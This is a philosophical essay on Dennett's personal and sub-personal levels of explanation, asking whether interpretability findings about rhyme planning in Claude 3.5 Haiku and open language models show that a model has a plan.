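# Personal and sub-personal levels as kinds of explanation, and what they imply about plans in AI models

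## Explanations that cite a person's plans and explanations that cite inner mechanisms

Philosophers of mind distinguish two ways of explaining what people do. A personal-level explanation cites what a whole person believes, wants, feels, plans or does. A sub-personal explanation cites the person's parts or internal organization, such as activity in a brain region. Daniel Dennett drew the distinction in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what exactly it divides. The distinction now also matters for AI, because researchers can read and alter the internal activity of language models, and several groups report finding planning there. Whether such a result shows that the model itself has a plan depends on how the two kinds of explanation relate.

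### One action explained twice

Suppose Ana gives a rhyming toast at a wedding. Her first line ends in "light" and her second in "night". One explanation of why she said "night" is that she wanted the toast to rhyme, settled on the word before she began the second line, and built the line to end with it. This explanation mentions only Ana and her aims.

Another answer starts with activity in her brain. Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five people who were awake and talking during brain surgery. For 127 of those neurons, firing in the half-second before a word depended on the sounds in the word. Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, asked two people with speech impaired by ALS to prepare nonsense words and then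 try to say them. In some speech areas, activity before the signal to speak carried information about all three consonants of the coming word, not just the first. A sub-personal explanation of Ana's "night" would describe how activity in cells like these led to movements of her tongue and lips.

The two answers may compete, so that a complete neural explanation would leave nothing for Ana's plan to explain. They may coincide, so that "Ana had planned to say 'night'" refers to the same state that a neuroscientist would describe in terms of firing rates. Or they may answer different questions, one about the point of saying "night" and the other about how her mouth came to produce it. Philosophers call the general issue the interface problem.

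The recordings don't settle the matter, partly because they don't extend as far ahead as Ana's plan. When an utterance had more than one word, Krasa and colleagues found that the preparatory activity was mostly for the first word, whereas Ana's plan reached to the end of a line she had not yet started. These cells help explain how she pronounced "night", but they explain little about how she chose it. A later study might well find cells that encode the rhyme word from the start of the line, but all three options would still be open.

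### The basic terms

The two explanations of Ana's behavior may differ in what they explain as well as in how they explain it. "Ana ended her line on 'night'" describes an action, while "Ana's tongue rose to her palate" describes a movement. Someone who thinks these are different things to explain will see less room for the two explanations to compete.

A psychological predicate is a word such as "believes", "decides" or "plans" that ascribes a mental state or activity to a person or to something else. For example, cognitive scientists write that the fusiform gyrus, a part of the brain, recognizes faces, or that the early visual system judges depth (both examples are from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). In *Psychology, Personal and Subpersonal*, Drayson (2017) defines personal psychological explanations as those that attribute psychological phenomena to the person, and subpersonal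 ones as those that attribute them to something below the level of the person. Other philosophers use "sub-personal" more broadly, to include accounts of firing rates and neurotransmitters that contain no psychological predicates.

Many psychological predicates ascribe propositional attitudes. These are mental states whose content we can express in a that-clause or a to-clause, such as the belief that the clock is slow, the hope that the meeting starts on time, or the intention to go home.

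Personal-level explanation applies more or less widely depending on what counts as a "person". On a demanding view, a person is a rational, reflective agent whom others can hold responsible, so personal-level explanation does not apply to infants, animals or machines. Most cognitive scientists use the word more loosely, to mean an individual or a whole cognitive system, and will ascribe personality traits even to a rat. Only in this looser sense can one sensibly ask whether a language model has a person-level plan, meaning a plan that belongs to the whole model as Ana's plan belongs to Ana. Using the phrase this way does not imply that the model is a person.

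The standard illustration of how a plan differs from a prediction is a shopping list that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if list and basket disagree, the shopper has to change the basket, while the detective has to change the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*. The same words can express either a prediction or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses the example "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction when a weak student says it and an expression of intention when the student means to fail. The difference feels clear enough, but Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, refused to rest a philosophical account on that feeling and wanted to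 know what the difference consists in.

A plan also differs from a habit in that someone who plans has settled on something beforehand. If Ana closes every toast with "good night" out of habit, the end of the toast is enough to prompt her, and she need not have decided anything in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman stresses this commitment, arguing that an intention is more than the strongest desire of the moment. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists marks of intention drawn from Bratman's work. An intention has the function of making the world match its content. It can concern distant outcomes, and its content can be abstract, so that many different outcomes would satisfy it. It resists reconsideration, has to cohere with the agent's other intentions, and serves as a central part of a larger system of plans.

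Most philosophers of action take an intention to be a mental state, largely because someone can intend to do something without having done anything about it yet. Donald Davidson called this pure intending, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates it with a reviewer who means to write about a book but hasn't opened it. A minority who follow Anscombe hold that when a man intends to visit the zoo next Thursday, his visit is already in progress, however faintly, and his intention is that progress rather than a state inside him. If the minority is right, anyone who searches a brain or a computer for the state that is the plan has misunderstood what a plan is.

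A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activity produces some result. The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a mechanism for working memory in which one component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles images and spatial movement, and a third coordinates them. If a proposed mechanism is real, changing a part should change the result in a predictable way, so researchers test mechanisms by intervening on them. A mechanistic finding about an AI model is a finding about which internal states cause its output. Researchers usually get it by reading or altering the model's internal activity.

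### The couplet experiment

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a special character, such as the newline between two lines of verse. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers at each token position, and some of its layers move information from earlier positions to later ones.

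In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (March 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produces rhymes. They worked at Anthropic and had full access to the model. Since single neurons in such models often serve several unrelated functions, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate part of the model with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, called features. Each feature is inactive on most inputs, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

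Lindsey and colleagues prompted a model to write a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the causes of "rabbit" backwards, they found important ones on the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the word "rabbit". A model could also write such a couplet by improvising, as the researchers had expected this one to do. It would write the second line word by word and, only when it reached the end, look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

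A trace of this kind describes the approximating network, so the researchers also intervened in the original model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switched on a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at one token position after another, and it changed the final word only at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line by promoting the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the study in which the model, with those features suppressed, wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

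In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected the "rabbit" feature or the "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". That line leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected feature controlled the ending even when this broke the couplet's rhyme. One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature sometimes represents the animal rather than the word.

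The 70% figure measures how often the model used an ending that the experimenters imposed, not how often it plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They describe their case studies in general as a biased sample, since their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

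Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because it requires access to the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Four studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in open models. They provide evidence about how general the result is, but they do not confirm or correct the original figures.

The most favourable study is the one by Maar and colleagues. They computed the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme sound and first lines with another. Adding that difference at a single token steered the second line to the new rhyme in all 23 models they tried, which had from 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), and they call implicit planning universal. But the last word of the first line was the only position where this worked in every model. On the newline, the effect was pronounced only in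 Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two models from Google. The position matters for the interpretation because the rhyme sound enters the text at the last word, so a change there may only alter what the model looks up later, when it needs a rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information present in a model from information the model uses. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the newline. They replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the ending switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although the classifier could read the rhyme in those models too.

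*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which shares an author with the original study, sets a stricter standard for planning. A model's internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Qwen-3 models with 14 billion parameters met both conditions on an easy task, where a representation of "accountant" led the model to write "an" rather than "a". On couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning. The model usually seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line only when it neared the end of the second.

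Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report backward planning in couplets for every model. Different tests probably explain part of the conflict. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, had the model fill in that word again, and found that it produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen always kept the first line, which may have supplied the rhyme whether or not the intermediate words prepared for it.

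The most recent result, from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), is also the least favourable. Jacopin tried the suppress-and-inject procedure on four small models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. It worked at a single position, as in the original, but that position was almost always the last token before the rhyme word. A word injected at the newline usually became the first word of the new line and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all of the newline's activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the original result holds, and notes that the test used features that write a word directly, so it could have missed a plan in another form.

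### What a finding could do for the claim that a model planned

"The model planned the rhyme" can mean that latent planning occurred inside the model, or that the whole model had a plan, as Ana did. Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning entirely by internal causes, so the right experiment proves that it occurred. A philosopher would question the second claim, and a mechanistic finding could relate to that claim in any of four ways.

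The finding could establish the claim outright, meaning that if the finding is true, the claim must be true too, with nothing else assumed. Some claims do follow this way. For example, if altering the activity at the newline changed the last word, then something at the newline affected the last word. The issue is whether "the model had a plan" follows just as directly.

The finding could establish the claim if combined with a linking premise, which connects an internal state to a mental state of the whole system, such as "Whatever plays the role of a plan is the system's plan." Friedman and Duede describe, and criticize, a research method that relies on such a step, in which researchers list the typical features of an intention, look for an internal representation that has them, and conclude that it is an intention. Two questions then remain: whether the premise is true, and whether the finding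 meets its conditions. More experiments can help answer the second question but may not help with the first.

A weaker possibility is that the finding counts as evidence. A finding $E$ is evidence for a claim $H$ when $E$ is more probable if $H$ is true than if it is false, and Bayes' theorem gives the strength:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

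Suppose that a model with a plan would show an early feature for its last word nine times in ten, and a model without one three times in ten. Finding the feature then triples the odds that the model had a plan. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how often the feature would appear without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could easily read its future tokens from its internal activity, but no one would say that it plans, so being able to read a future word this way is only weak evidence of a plan.

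The finding could instead refute the claim. This usually also takes a premise, but one about what is necessary for a plan rather than what is sufficient. For example, someone might hold that nobody has planned a rhyme unless something about the ending was fixed before the line began. Showing that nothing up to and including the newline influenced the ending would then refute the claim for that couplet. Failing to find an influence is much weaker than showing that there was none. In cases where Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words, they allow that the model may not have been planning, or that their transcoder may have missed the features.

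## Dennett's 1969 distinction, tested on pain, reasons and awareness

The terms "personal" and "sub-personal" come from an attempt to explain how talk about minds relates to talk about nervous systems. In *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett (1969) wanted to avoid both dualism, which takes minds to be non-physical, and the identity theory, which takes each mental event to be a physical event in the brain. He thought many people accepted the identity theory only because they wrongly supposed that dualism was the only alternative.

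The book grew out of a thesis Dennett wrote at Oxford in the 1960s under the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his foreword to a later collection about it, *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, 2015), he recalls a student discussion of Anscombe's *Intention*. The group was considering what to say about someone who tries to raise an arm that has gone numb. Dennett suggested finding out what happens in the brain when someone tries this, and the others stared at him. They took the puzzle to be about how we use the word "try", so facts about nerves seemed irrelevant to them.

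Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that philosophers often mistake a question about a person for a question about machinery inside the person, and Dennett had some sympathy with them. *Personal and sub-personal* (Hornsby, 2000), which defends the 1969 view, gives the example of someone who boards a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. If she had thought otherwise, she would have boarded a different one. That is the difference her thinking made, and Hornsby sees no further puzzle about how a thought could make a difference at all.

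The philosopher Jerry Fodor considered why the cereal Wheaties is "the breakfast of champions". A dietician might say that it contains vitamins, while a follower of Ryle might say that a fair number of champions eat it for breakfast, which is what the phrase means. Fodor took Ryle to think that these answers compete. In *Brainstorms*, a collection of his 1970s essays, Dennett (1981) replied that people can ask two different questions in the same words, so the conceptual answer can be right and still leave room for a causal one.

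But Dennett was unwilling to leave the two kinds of answer unconnected, as he thought Ryle's followers did. He wrote that pains and nerve impulses must be related somehow, and that working out how is also a job for philosophers.

### Nouns that do not refer

Dennett began by questioning whether mental nouns name anything. If Ana gives up a weekend for her sister's sake, it would be silly to ask where the sake is or which part of the sister it is identical with. The word "sake" has a use only in a few phrases. Dennett called such nouns non-referential and suspected that many mental nouns, perhaps all, are like this. "Unicorn" also names nothing, but only because there happen to be no unicorns.

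On this approach, one looks at whole sentences. A scientist can ask what goes on in Ana when "Ana had a thought about the toast" is true, without looking for an object that the word "thought" refers to. Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard describe this stance as ontological neutrality, meaning that one puts off deciding what exists until one has seen how mental sentences and scientific sentences relate. Likewise, it could be true that Ana planned to say "night" even if no item in her brain was the plan.

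One might object that the comparison with "sake" is too weak to support this much of the argument, since people count, date and revise plans and cite them as causes, and nobody does that with sakes.

  

Dennett gave up this neutrality later in the book. He argued that putting mental and physical terms in separate categories avoids dualism only if the terms in only one category, the physical, refer to anything. Hornsby notes that many philosophers reject this step because they think a single item can have a role in both kinds of explanation.

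### Pain: leaving the subject behind

Suppose Ana picks up a hot pan and drops it. She feels pain, knows which hand hurts, and lets go because of the pain. Dennett thought that we can explain no more than this at the personal level. Any other kind of explanation has to describe the nerves that carry signals in from the hand and out to the muscles.

That account could be complete and still not be about pain. Dennett wrote that in moving to it "we abandon the subject matter of pains as well". Pains are feelings that people have, whereas the new account concerns the organization of a nervous system and the movements of a body. Hornsby contrasts this with gases. The behaviour of molecules explains why a gas obeys the gas laws, so the lower level explains again what the higher level already explained. On her reading of Dennett, the sub-personal level does not do this for explanations of persons.

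If planning is like pain, the couplet experiment cannot show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a plan. An account of the model's features and their effects, however detailed, would not be about plans. Whether the model planned would depend on personal-level considerations, such as whether its writing makes sense as the work of something that aims at a rhyme. Likewise, Jacopin's failure to find early control of the rhyme in small models would not show that they had no plans.

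Pain is a favourable case for this view, though, because what matters about a pain is largely how it feels, and a wiring diagram seems to leave that out. A plan, by contrast, has content and is supposed to guide what happens next, and an account of inner workings might well capture both.

### Reasons: an inner event settles which one was real

Dennett treated reasons differently. Suppose Ana had two reasons to end her line on "night": it rhymed with "light", and the groom's surname was Knight. Either would make sense of her choice, but she may have acted on only one of them. What makes the rhyme her real reason?

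*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract, quotes Dennett's answer that the information processing that caused Ana's action included "an event with the content of my real reason". On this view, a fact about the processing inside Ana settles a question about her as a person. The abstract describes this as close to the idea of a language of thought, in which the brain encodes a person's reasons much as a sentence encodes a message.

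In the 1969 book, an inner event gets its content from what normally causes it and from whether its effects on behaviour are appropriate. Dennett imagined an animal with a signal that occurs only when food is nearby. If the signal makes the animal stop searching and start eating, the animal has recognized food as food. Without such an effect, we have no grounds for saying so, however reliably the signal occurs near food.

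Some of the results on couplets differ under Dennett's test. The "rabbit" feature seems to have had a suitable cause and effects. The rhyme information that Ma and Rui decoded in the Qwen and Llama models had hardly any effect on the ending, so under this test it would not count as the model recognizing anything.

On the reasons view, the couplet experiment bears directly on whether the rhyme was the model's reason for writing "rabbit", but it doesn't settle the question. An event with the content "rabbit" need not have the content "this will rhyme with 'grab it'". Control of the ending isn't enough either, since the injected "green" feature controlled an ending that didn't rhyme. More importantly, Dennett was describing what happens "when I do something for a reason". His principle identifies the real reason of someone who acts for reasons, and it doesn't establish whether a language model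 acts for reasons.

Dennett's remarks about computers in the same book raise another difficulty. He held that an electrical state in a computer has only the significance that builders and programmers give it by linking it to inputs and outputs. Brain events get their significance through evolution and learning, which he understood as selection among connections in the brain. A language model fits neither description neatly. Its "rabbit" feature became linked to rhymes through training, without a programmer making the link. Someone who thinks that training resembles learning could therefore accept Dennett's account of content and reject his 1969 verdict on computers.

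There is also some reason to doubt that Dennett meant anything as definite as a sentence in the brain. He described the ascription of content to neural events as a "heuristic overlay" on the physical theory, a further interpretation of events that the theory already covers. If so, a scientist could find the event that caused Ana's choice, but saying that it had the content of her reason would be an interpretation. In *Brainstorms* he was openly wary of Fodor's claim that having a belief is standing in a computational relation to an inner formula.

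### Awareness: two new words for one old one

Dennett thought that the ordinary word "aware" conflates two things, and he proposed a term for each. A person is aware₁ of something if it is the content of the state that feeds the part of her brain that produces speech, so she can report it. She is aware₂ of something if it is the content of an inner event directing her current behaviour. Someone who drives home deep in conversation may steer round every bend and remember none of them. She was aware₂ of the bends but not aware₁ of them.

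Both terms apply to the driver rather than to a part of her, but whether they apply depends on what is going on inside her. In Dennett's phrase, they have "subpersonal-criteria". He replaced the ordinary concept of awareness with these terms, whereas he left the ordinary concept of pain alone, and kept the ordinary concept of a reason but said what inner fact makes it apply.

Dennett also used the inner workings to explain why people seem unable to be wrong about what they are thinking, which is puzzling at the personal level. He suggested that human reports of thoughts are like those of a machine that prints reports of its own logical states, where being in a given state is simply what makes it print the corresponding report. The machine could misprint a word, but it couldn't mistake one state for another, because it never has to identify its states. He later gave up the claim that people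 really are incorrigible in this way, and offered the account as an explanation of why philosophers so often believe it.

One could divide "plan" into two senses, as Dennett did with "aware". A system would plan₁ an ending if it could report the ending before reaching it, and plan₂ an ending if an inner event with that content directed the words leading up to it. The carrot couplet would then be a case of planning₂, and the whole model would be the planner by definition. The experiment did not test for planning₁. These terms make the question easy to answer, but someone who doubted that the model had a plan in the sense in which Ana had one could accept all of this and still doubt it.

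*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* concludes from the three cases that Dennett's distinction never came with a fixed account of how the levels relate. On its view, personal-level concepts may stand on their own, correspond to inner processes or change in response to them, and philosophers who defend one of these options are disagreeing about a shared subject. The passages support this as a reading of Dennett, but they give weaker support to the further claim that all three relations are legitimate, since Dennett may have treated the cases differently because he had not made up his mind. The significance of the couplet experiment depends on whether planning most resembles pain, reasons or awareness. Reasons seem to me the closest fit, and a defender of mechanistic evidence could argue that they fit because a plan, like a reason, has a content and is supposed to bring about what it is a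 plan for.

### What the distinction divided in 1969

Dennett originally used the distinction for ways of describing and explaining people, though philosophers now often speak of personal and sub-personal states, as if it sorted items in the mind. In his 1969 book, he contrasted an "explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" with a level of brains and events in the nervous system, and elsewhere wrote of "stories", "modes of discourse" and modes of description or explanation. Danzer, who collects these passages in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), concludes that the distinction applied to ways of talking about people and not to the things talked about. Drayson agrees in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014).

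The difference matters because two descriptions can pick out one thing. A philosopher can accept that "Ana decided on 'night'" and "such-and-such a network settled into this pattern" belong to different levels and still hold that they describe the same event. Dennett would have resisted that identification in 1969, but he needed his separate argument about non-referential nouns to do so, because the existence of two levels of explanation does not rule it out.

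In the original sense, "personal" and "sub-personal" describe explanations, so the "rabbit" feature itself is neither. An explanation that cites the feature is sub-personal, while one that cites the model's plan is personal-level. It remains open whether both explanations could be about the same state.

### The dispute over Dennett's purpose

Drayson and Danzer disagree about why Dennett drew the distinction. In the 1960s some psychologists began to explain abilities such as seeing depth by dividing them among subsystems that "discriminate" or "evaluate". Critics objected that only a whole person can do such things. According to Drayson, Dennett introduced the distinction to defend the psychologists, by showing that an explanation can ascribe mental states to parts of a person and still be genuinely psychological.

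Danzer replies that the 1969 book emphatically rejects such ascriptions, and the text supports him. "People can reason, but brains cannot", Dennett wrote, any more than feet can flee or a hand can sign a contract. He also dismissed theories that replace the little man in the head with a committee. In a footnote in *Brainstorms*, he called that dismissal "a big mistake". By then he had come to admire how programmers in artificial intelligence divide a clever system into less clever ones, and keep dividing until each remaining task is simple enough for a machine to do. So Dennett did give the defence that Drayson describes, but some years after he drew the distinction. This is consistent with his recollection in the 2015 foreword that he arrived at the distinction while trying to understand what Ryle was doing, though he wrote that more than forty years later.

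Drayson's reading has some basis in the book. In 1969 Dennett was already willing to say that a neural event carries a message or has content, as in the example of the animal and its food signal, but he refused to say that a part of the brain reasons. He therefore allowed psychological explanations below the level of the person if "psychological" covers anything with content, but not if it covers only what thinkers do. Applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 1969 position would permit the claim "this feature represents 'rabbit'" and rule out "this feature plans the line".

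Hornsby and Danzer disagree about whether Dennett's distinction changed when he changed his mind about committees. Hornsby thinks that he abandoned his early view in the 1970s, including the idea that personal-level explanation is independent of other kinds. Danzer thinks it more likely that Dennett kept the distinction and changed only his opinion about what one can sensibly say at the sub-personal level, since otherwise he would have redefined his terms without telling anyone. The footnote fits Danzer's account, because in it Dennett withdraws a claim about committees but does not change the distinction. In his replies in the 2015 volume, however, Dennett concedes part of Hornsby's point. He says he drifted away from two of Ryle's ideas without explicitly giving them up. He stopped stressing that personal-level explanations are non-mechanistic, and he came to care more about whether they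 predict behaviour than about whether they make it intelligible.

A similar disagreement surrounds Dennett's 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. It discusses an illusion in which a green circle flashes and then a red one flashes nearby. People report a single circle that moves and turns red on the way. They may have experienced the movement, or they may have experienced two still circles and immediately misremembered them. Dennett argued that no evidence could decide between these accounts, and that there is no further fact to discover. In a review of the book, Sedivy (1995) objects that Dennett was using facts about the brain to overrule the facts of experience, contrary to Ryle, Wittgenstein and his own earlier work. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness: Only at the Personal Level*, argues that Dennett kept the levels sharply apart throughout. Sedivy's charge of inconsistency overlooks Dennett's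 1969 treatment of awareness, in which he was already using facts about the brain to reshape a personal-level concept.

Dennett's view of belief also shifted, though more in emphasis than in substance. In the early 1970s he introduced the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it is rational and has beliefs and desires. He wrote that whether the strategy works is a practical matter, which can be settled without asking whether the thing "really" has beliefs, and many readers concluded that he regarded beliefs as useful fictions. In *Brainstorms* he proposed that to believe that snow is white is to be something whose behaviour others can predict by attributing that belief to it, so two believers need not share any type of inner state. "Real Patterns" (1991) defended a mild realism, on which a pattern in data is real if the data can be described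 more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs are real because behaviour contains patterns of this kind. In 2015 he added that ascribing beliefs to people and ascribing them to chess computers lie on a continuum from more literal uses to more fanciful ones. On this later view, a language model could have a plan if treating it as a planner captured a real pattern in what it writes, and a feature at the newline would help to explain why the pattern is there.

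## The view that reasons and mechanisms give different kinds of understanding

Dennett wrote in 1969 that moving from a person's pain to her nerves changes the subject. Some philosophers hold that the same is true of beliefs, intentions and plans. On this view, called the autonomy reading, personal-level explanation is governed by norms of rationality and cannot be derived from or reduced to sub-personal explanation. John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby are its best-known defenders. Donald Davidson held a version that concedes more to the brain sciences.

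### The argument

When we say that Ana takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain, we explain her action by showing that it is sensible, given what she thinks and wants. McDowell describes such explanations as presenting things "as they rationally ought to be", or nearly so. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, pairs this with McDowell's description of the other kind of explanation, which presents an event as an instance of "how things generally tend to happen". Saying that the umbrella sheds water because of its coating is an explanation of this second kind, since it fits the event into a general pattern without showing that it was sensible.

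The argument built on this contrast has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To ascribe a belief, desire or intention to someone is to fit it into a pattern that makes her conduct intelligible as roughly what it rationally ought to be.
2. A description of a mechanism tells us what its parts do and what causes what. The standard of what it would be rational to think or do has no counterpart there.
3. So no description of a mechanism can by itself amount to ascribing a belief, desire or intention.

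The first premise is that we identify beliefs largely by their logical relations to other beliefs, so a belief is no longer the same if those relations change enough. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, considers a woman who believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she then says something that sounds like "Tahiti is west of Honolulu", we have probably misunderstood her. Davidson bases this on how we identify beliefs, not on surveys showing that such contradictions are rare. An interpreter therefore has to use her own standards of good reasoning to work out what someone else thinks.

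Davidson argues that someone who studies thinkers has to find them rational, while a physicist doesn't have to find quarks rational. This supports the second premise. Norms also enter physics, since physicists prefer simple theories to complicated ones, but those norms apply to the theories and not to the quarks.

The contrast goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who was writing about knowledge. If Ana knows that it is 20 degrees, we can ask how she knows, and her answer may be good or bad, but we can't ask whether a thermometer is justified in registering 20 degrees, however reliable it is. Sellars called the domain in which such questions arise the "space of reasons". McDowell places beliefs and intentions there too, and contrasts the space of reasons with the "realm of law", where natural laws explain what happens.

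McDowell thinks that responding to reasons is part of normal human maturation, not something supernatural. Children come to do it as they learn a language, and he compares this with the bodily changes of puberty. He calls the result a second nature. A cat can be aware of its prey without a second nature, but it can't ask whether its grounds for pouncing are good. McDowell thinks that without some capacity to question its grounds in this way, a creature would be affected by a reason merely as a cause.

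The argument's conclusion is weaker than it may look, because one set of facts can determine another even if we describe the two in unrelated vocabularies. A full list of the coloured dots in a painting doesn't contain the word "face", yet the dots determine whether the painting shows a face. Similarly, a list of facts about a mechanism might contain no mention of plans and still determine whether there is one. To rule this out, a defender of the argument has to show that no general premise links the two vocabularies.

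One such argument is that rationality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules captures what it would be reasonable to think or do in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* treats this separately from the argument that rationality is constitutive of the mental. If the uncodifiability argument is right, nobody could write down a pattern of causes and effects that matches the pattern of good reasons, so it would be hard to state a general linking premise. It is less clear that the argument limits what a mechanism can do, because a trained neural network doesn't work from a list of rules either.

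### What makes a plan possible and what it consists in

When Ana promises aloud to give a toast, her lungs push air past her vocal cords. She couldn't make the promise aloud without this, but the promise consists in her committing herself to someone, not in the movement of air. McDowell draws this contrast for mental states, between what enables someone to be in a state and what constitutes her being in it. On the autonomy reading, brain science explains what enables someone to be in a mental state.

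This leaves scientists plenty to do. Hornsby lists capacities we take for granted when we explain people's actions, such as recognizing faces, understanding words, calculating and moving an arm at will. Scientists can ask how we do these things and which properties of our brains allow it. She regards these as good questions, which arise because we don't yet know the facts. She thinks trouble arises only when someone offers the answers as an account of what it is to do something intentionally.

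Hornsby also thinks that the contrast leaves scientists free to propose mechanisms that don't mirror the order in a person's thinking. Anyone who can think that Ana admires Ben can also think that Ben admires Ana, and some philosophers have inferred from such regularities that the brain must contain sentence-like structures and manipulate them by rule. The rival connectionist approach models the mind with networks of simple connected units, which today's language models also use, on a much larger scale. A few philosophers who expected this approach to succeed concluded that people have no beliefs. Hornsby replies that the success of such networks would give no reason to doubt that people have beliefs, because the mechanism need not share the order found in their thinking.

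Facts are sometimes hard to place on one side of the contrast. Dennett thought that an inner event settled whether Ana's real reason for saying "night" was the rhyme or the groom's name, Knight. That makes the inner event look like part of what it is to act on a reason. Hornsby could answer without mentioning the brain, by asking what Ana would have said if the groom had been called Bell. But perhaps either reason would have been enough on its own. Then Ana would have said "night" whatever the groom's name was, and we can't use the question about Bell to find out whether the name played any part. A defender of autonomy has to say either that something else about Ana settles the matter or that nothing does.

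### Hornsby on causes

Hornsby argues that we cannot find thoughts making a difference at the sub-personal level, although she does not deny that they affect what happens. Her argument starts from Descartes, who held that the soul moves a gland in the middle of the brain, which drives fluid through the nerves and so moves the hand. The soul can't be willing the gland to move, because people can move their hands without knowing anything about glands, so it must will the hand to move. But the soul can directly move only the gland, and a rational being who moves one thing by means of another has to know how the second affects the first, as someone who raises a blind by pulling a cord does. The soul lacks that knowledge, so its power over the hand looks like magic.

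Replacing the soul with a piece of brain doesn't help, because the piece of brain would have to move the hand either directly, from a distance, or indirectly, using knowledge that pieces of brain don't have. Hornsby concludes that both accounts leave out the person, who is the one thing with the power to move her hand when she wants to. If someone asks how she moves it, the right answer may be simply that she is able to.

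Hornsby expects physicalists, who hold that mental events are physical, to reply that they never said a piece of brain has an agent's powers. The reply seems good, since a neuron doesn't need to know anything to make a muscle contract. Her argument works against people who treat some inner part as a small agent, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that events in the brain cause the hand to move.

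She is more persuasive about how philosophers redescribe what people do. They write "two beliefs producing a third" instead of saying that someone reached a conclusion. In their description nobody reaches a conclusion, and an event that was intelligible as reasoning becomes one state causing another. Similarly, in the couplet experiment, "The 'rabbit' feature promoted the word 'like'" does not mean the same as "The model wrote 'like' because it was leading up to a comparison with a rabbit", and only the second sentence gives a reason.

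### Whether a mental event is also a physical one

Davidson agreed that explanations by reasons are irreducible, but he thought that each mental event is also a physical event. He explained how both could be true with a story about a drowsy person counting sheep. A goat sometimes slips into the line, and the counter has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat". The counter can still number every animal and list the goats as 3, 9, 10 and 11, but can't state a generalization that goes beyond the animals already counted, such as that goats have horns. Similarly, every intention might have a physical description even though no physical term picks out intentions in general.

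Davidson's main argument that mental events are physical events, from his 1970 paper "Mental Events", combines three claims. Mental events cause physical events and are caused by them. Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two under some description. No strict laws connect events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms. If all three are true, a mental event that causes a bodily movement must also have a physical description, and a strict law covers it under that description.

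McDowell and Hornsby reject the identity as well as the reduction. Hornsby objects that physicalists who accept the identity have trouble saying what the mind contributes. If the physical causes of a hand's rising are enough to make it rise, it seems to make no difference that one of them was also a thought. Davidson answers that events are causes however we describe them, so if the thought is the event that moved the hand, then the thought moved the hand. Hornsby would still ask whether it did so because of what the person was thinking, and the identity alone doesn't settle that.

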